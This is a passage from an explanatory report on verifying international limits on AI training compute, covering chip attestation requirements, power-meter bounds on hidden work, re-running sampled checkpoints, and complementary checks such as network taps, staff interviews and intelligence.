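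Penalties also matter. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute providers, so that one caught making false reports could lose its right to operate or its access to new chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, under an international agreement, a cloud provider or host government would notice a violation before the Verifier does. If it didn't report the violation, that could count as evidence that it was involved.

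### Readings from machines that the operator owns

An auditor who receives readings from the company's own software still has to trust the company. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their classifier can be used against a hardware owner only if the chips meet three requirements:

1. **Protected counters.** The monitoring software must take its readings from a source that the owner cannot alter. Otherwise the owner's software could return any figures it liked.
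2. **Signed transmission.** The hardware must sign the readings with a built-in key, so that nobody can change them on the way to the verifier. Each set must also be tied to a fresh request, so that the owner cannot send old readings again.
3. **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware must confirm that it is running the approved program, including the approved classifier, and not one that labels every job "inference".

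The protected counters and verified monitoring software did not exist in November 2026, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Signed transmission is closer to being available, because chips such as the H100 can already sign statements about their own firmware. But a signature proves only that nobody changed the readings after the chip signed them. An owner who could change the counters first could make the chip sign false readings.

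Baker and colleagues explain that these protections are hard to build because the same chip has to do the customer's work and provide the evidence about it, and because manufacturers have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security. Related protections have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the chips come from the country under scrutiny, the Verifier may not trust their design.

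Even perfect readings would cover only the chips that send them. A verifier would also need to know how many chips the owner has and where they are.

Sensors that the verifier owns, such as external power meters, avoid many of these problems. The verifier can buy them from suppliers it trusts and add them to existing data centres. The data centre's owner then worries that the devices might be used to spy on its work or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one published design. The data centre's owner could scan the devices, keep them off the internet and take apart a random sample.

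These sensors are easier to trust but less precise. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin of error small might take one sensor for every AI chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper, but more undeclared work could fit within the margin of error.

### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that margin for a power meter. Their earlier paper had looked for the rhythm of training in a building's power draw, but this one used only the total energy to work out how many operations it could account for.

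The energy a chip uses per operation varies. Measurements on an A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the number format made the biggest difference. Within the 16-bit format alone, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because multiplying some numbers switches more of the chip's circuits than multiplying others. A reading of 219 joules could therefore mean 100 trillion 16-bit operations or nearly 200 trillion.

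The analysis assumes, in the verifier's favor, that the meter is accurate and that the verifier has already confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the declared number format. *β* is the amount of additional work that could then have run without making the energy total suspicious. It is expressed as a multiple of the operations the machine could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format.

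| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Share of the capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 |
| *r*₁, *r*₂ | Lowest and highest energy per operation for the declared work | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| *r*₀ | Lowest energy per operation for hidden work | 0.51 picojoules |
| *ΔP* | Uncertainty about power that does not go into calculation | 41.2 watts |
| *F* | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
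| *γ* | Peak speed in the hidden work's format, divided by *F* | 2 |

There are two limits on hidden work. One comes from energy. The measured total is the sum of the energy for declared work, hidden work and overhead, such as the power a chip draws while idle. The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain, up to *r*₂ for each declared operation plus the highest plausible overhead. The declared work may really have used only *r*₁ per operation, with the lowest overhead. The difference is energy that the verifier cannot assign, and dividing it by *r*₀ gives the largest number of hidden operations it could have paid for. As a multiple of capacity:

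*energy limit = [h × (r₂ − r₁) + ΔP/F] / r₀*

The other limit is the machine's capacity. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, so hidden work has at most 1 − *h* left. If it uses a number format that runs *γ* times as fast, then:

*capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ*

Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so *β* is the smaller of the two.

With the values in the table, the declared work contributes 0.42 × 1.09, or 0.46 picojoules of uncertainty. The overhead contributes 41.2 watts divided by 312 trillion operations per second, or 0.13 picojoules. Their sum, 0.59, divided by 0.51 gives an energy limit of 1.16. The capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16.

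The two limits are equal because 0.42 is the worst case for the verifier. When the declared work uses more of the machine, the energy limit rises but the capacity limit falls. At 90% use, *β* is only 0.2. Large AI jobs often run much closer to the worst case, and at the 34% utilisation used in earlier examples, *β* would be about 0.99.

A meter alone cannot rule out hidden work slightly larger than the most the machine could have done in its declared format. Hidden work can exceed that maximum because it may use a faster format.

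This bound deliberately sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value for the verifier, and no one has shown that a real job could combine all of these values. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity while the total energy still looked normal. The true worst case for an A100 under these assumptions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity.

More information or stronger assumptions reduce the bound:

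| Added to the meter and the check on number format | *β* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| Also assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Also assuming that the chip was active for the whole period | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it needs, which removes most of the gap between *r*₁ and *r*₂. The researchers assumed that differences between the verifier's machines and the owner's would leave an uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They measured differences of 2% to 3% between A100s but did not test other types of chip.

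Clock speed matters because a chip's voltage changes with it, and voltage affects the energy of each operation. The researchers estimate the effect at a factor of about 1.5. A verifier in 2026 has no deployable method for reliably measuring clock speed on a machine the owner controls. Without that measurement, re-running the work leaves *β* at around 1, which is hardly better than using the meter alone.

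The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two AI workloads, which used at least 2.53 picojoules. The lowest figure, 0.51 picojoules, is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same unexplained energy could power about a fifth as many operations as at 0.51. Both AI workloads were versions of one layer from a trained language model, and the researchers caution that other useful work might need less energy.

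The figure of 0.059 is therefore a target that verifiers cannot yet reach, and it would be precise enough for only some rules. Nobody has tested whether the A100 fractions apply to the company's 90-day maximum of about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If they do, the meter could miss up to 3.6 × 10^25 operations on its own and 1.8 × 10^24 in the best case. The best-case figure is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 but above the 10^24 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, so a training run that the treaty prohibits could fit within the uncertainty.

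This result does not rule out using power to classify jobs. A meter might show that training probably took place even though it could not show how large the run was.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

Even without a power meter, re-running work can also confirm details of a job that a classifier cannot. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. In the method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

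The work could take place on a small "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and secures the chips and the developer controls what information leaves the room, so the developer would not have to hand over its model.

Suppose the company declares a 90-day training run with 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, each lasting about two hours. If 5% of the intervals are false, re-running 60 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This takes 6% of the original computing, or 54 days on a trusted cluster of 400 H100s. If only one interval is false, re-running 60 has a 6% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every interval in ways that need less computing, such as checking whether the weights change abruptly or whether the model has memorized the data it was just trained on.

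An honest result may not match exactly, because AI chips can produce slightly different answers to the same calculation. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration, but researchers have done only limited testing of the method.

A successful check would show the verifier which model the customer started from and what data the customer used. This would distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training, which telemetry does poorly. Reinforcement learning is harder to check. One safeguard against false declarations is to make the developer use its training data in a random order, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during training, so that data can't be shuffled beforehand.

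The method also confirms only the work the customer has declared, because an undeclared job has no checkpoints to re-run. The verifier would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time, and classifiers and power readings could help with that.

### Classification among other checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks for the Verifier: confirming that declared work happened as described, that this work follows the rules, that known clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden clusters. They identify six largely independent ways, or "layers", to approach all four tasks. They don't include workload classification among the six, and consider it a useful supplement that is too coarse to complete any of the tasks alone.

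| Check | What it adds to classification | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chips | Proof of which code and data produced a model | Some chips can attest to their firmware; protected monitoring did not exist in November 2026 |
| Network taps | A record of what the chips sent each other | Taps and the methods for analysing their data were open research problems in July 2025 |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Confirmation of declared work and an estimate of how much else ran | Early tests on single GPUs and simulations by late 2026; no complete system |
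| Whistleblower programmes | Knowledge of a project's purpose and of false declarations | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's cooperation | Already in use for other agreements |

Network taps would give a verifier much more detail than the flow records that cloud companies use now, because taps would copy the data itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that one server's connection carries around 100 gigabytes per second. At that rate, the company's 500 servers would produce around 50 terabytes per second, so the taps would have to keep only small random samples. An owner that encrypts the traffic would also have to share the keys.

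Interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how well people can lie. They could work best when a technical check has already raised a specific question. For example, an interviewer who knows that one cluster's readings changed on 3 March can ask several engineers separately what happened that day. Both sides could agree on the permitted topics in advance to protect trade secrets.

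These estimates of readiness are mostly from mid-2025. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published the same month as Baker and colleagues' paper, is somewhat more optimistic, concluding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others would need major investment. One of its proposals combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential tests.

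Unlike most of these methods, classification uses few enough resources to run continuously on every large job. A verifier could use it to decide where to send inspectors or which checkpoints to re-run. These inspections and re-runs would then supply the evidence for any accusation.

But classification can help with only part of the problem, mainly showing that chips are not doing large-scale training. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this as a separate goal from finding the chips and certifying tests of finished models.

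Baker and colleagues point out that a government planning a violation would choose the route least likely to get it caught. Suppose a treaty's Verifier has a 95% chance of detecting secret training in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. The government would build a hidden one, and a classifier that raised the 95% to 99% would not change that choice. The Verifier would do better to track AI chips from the factory onwards.
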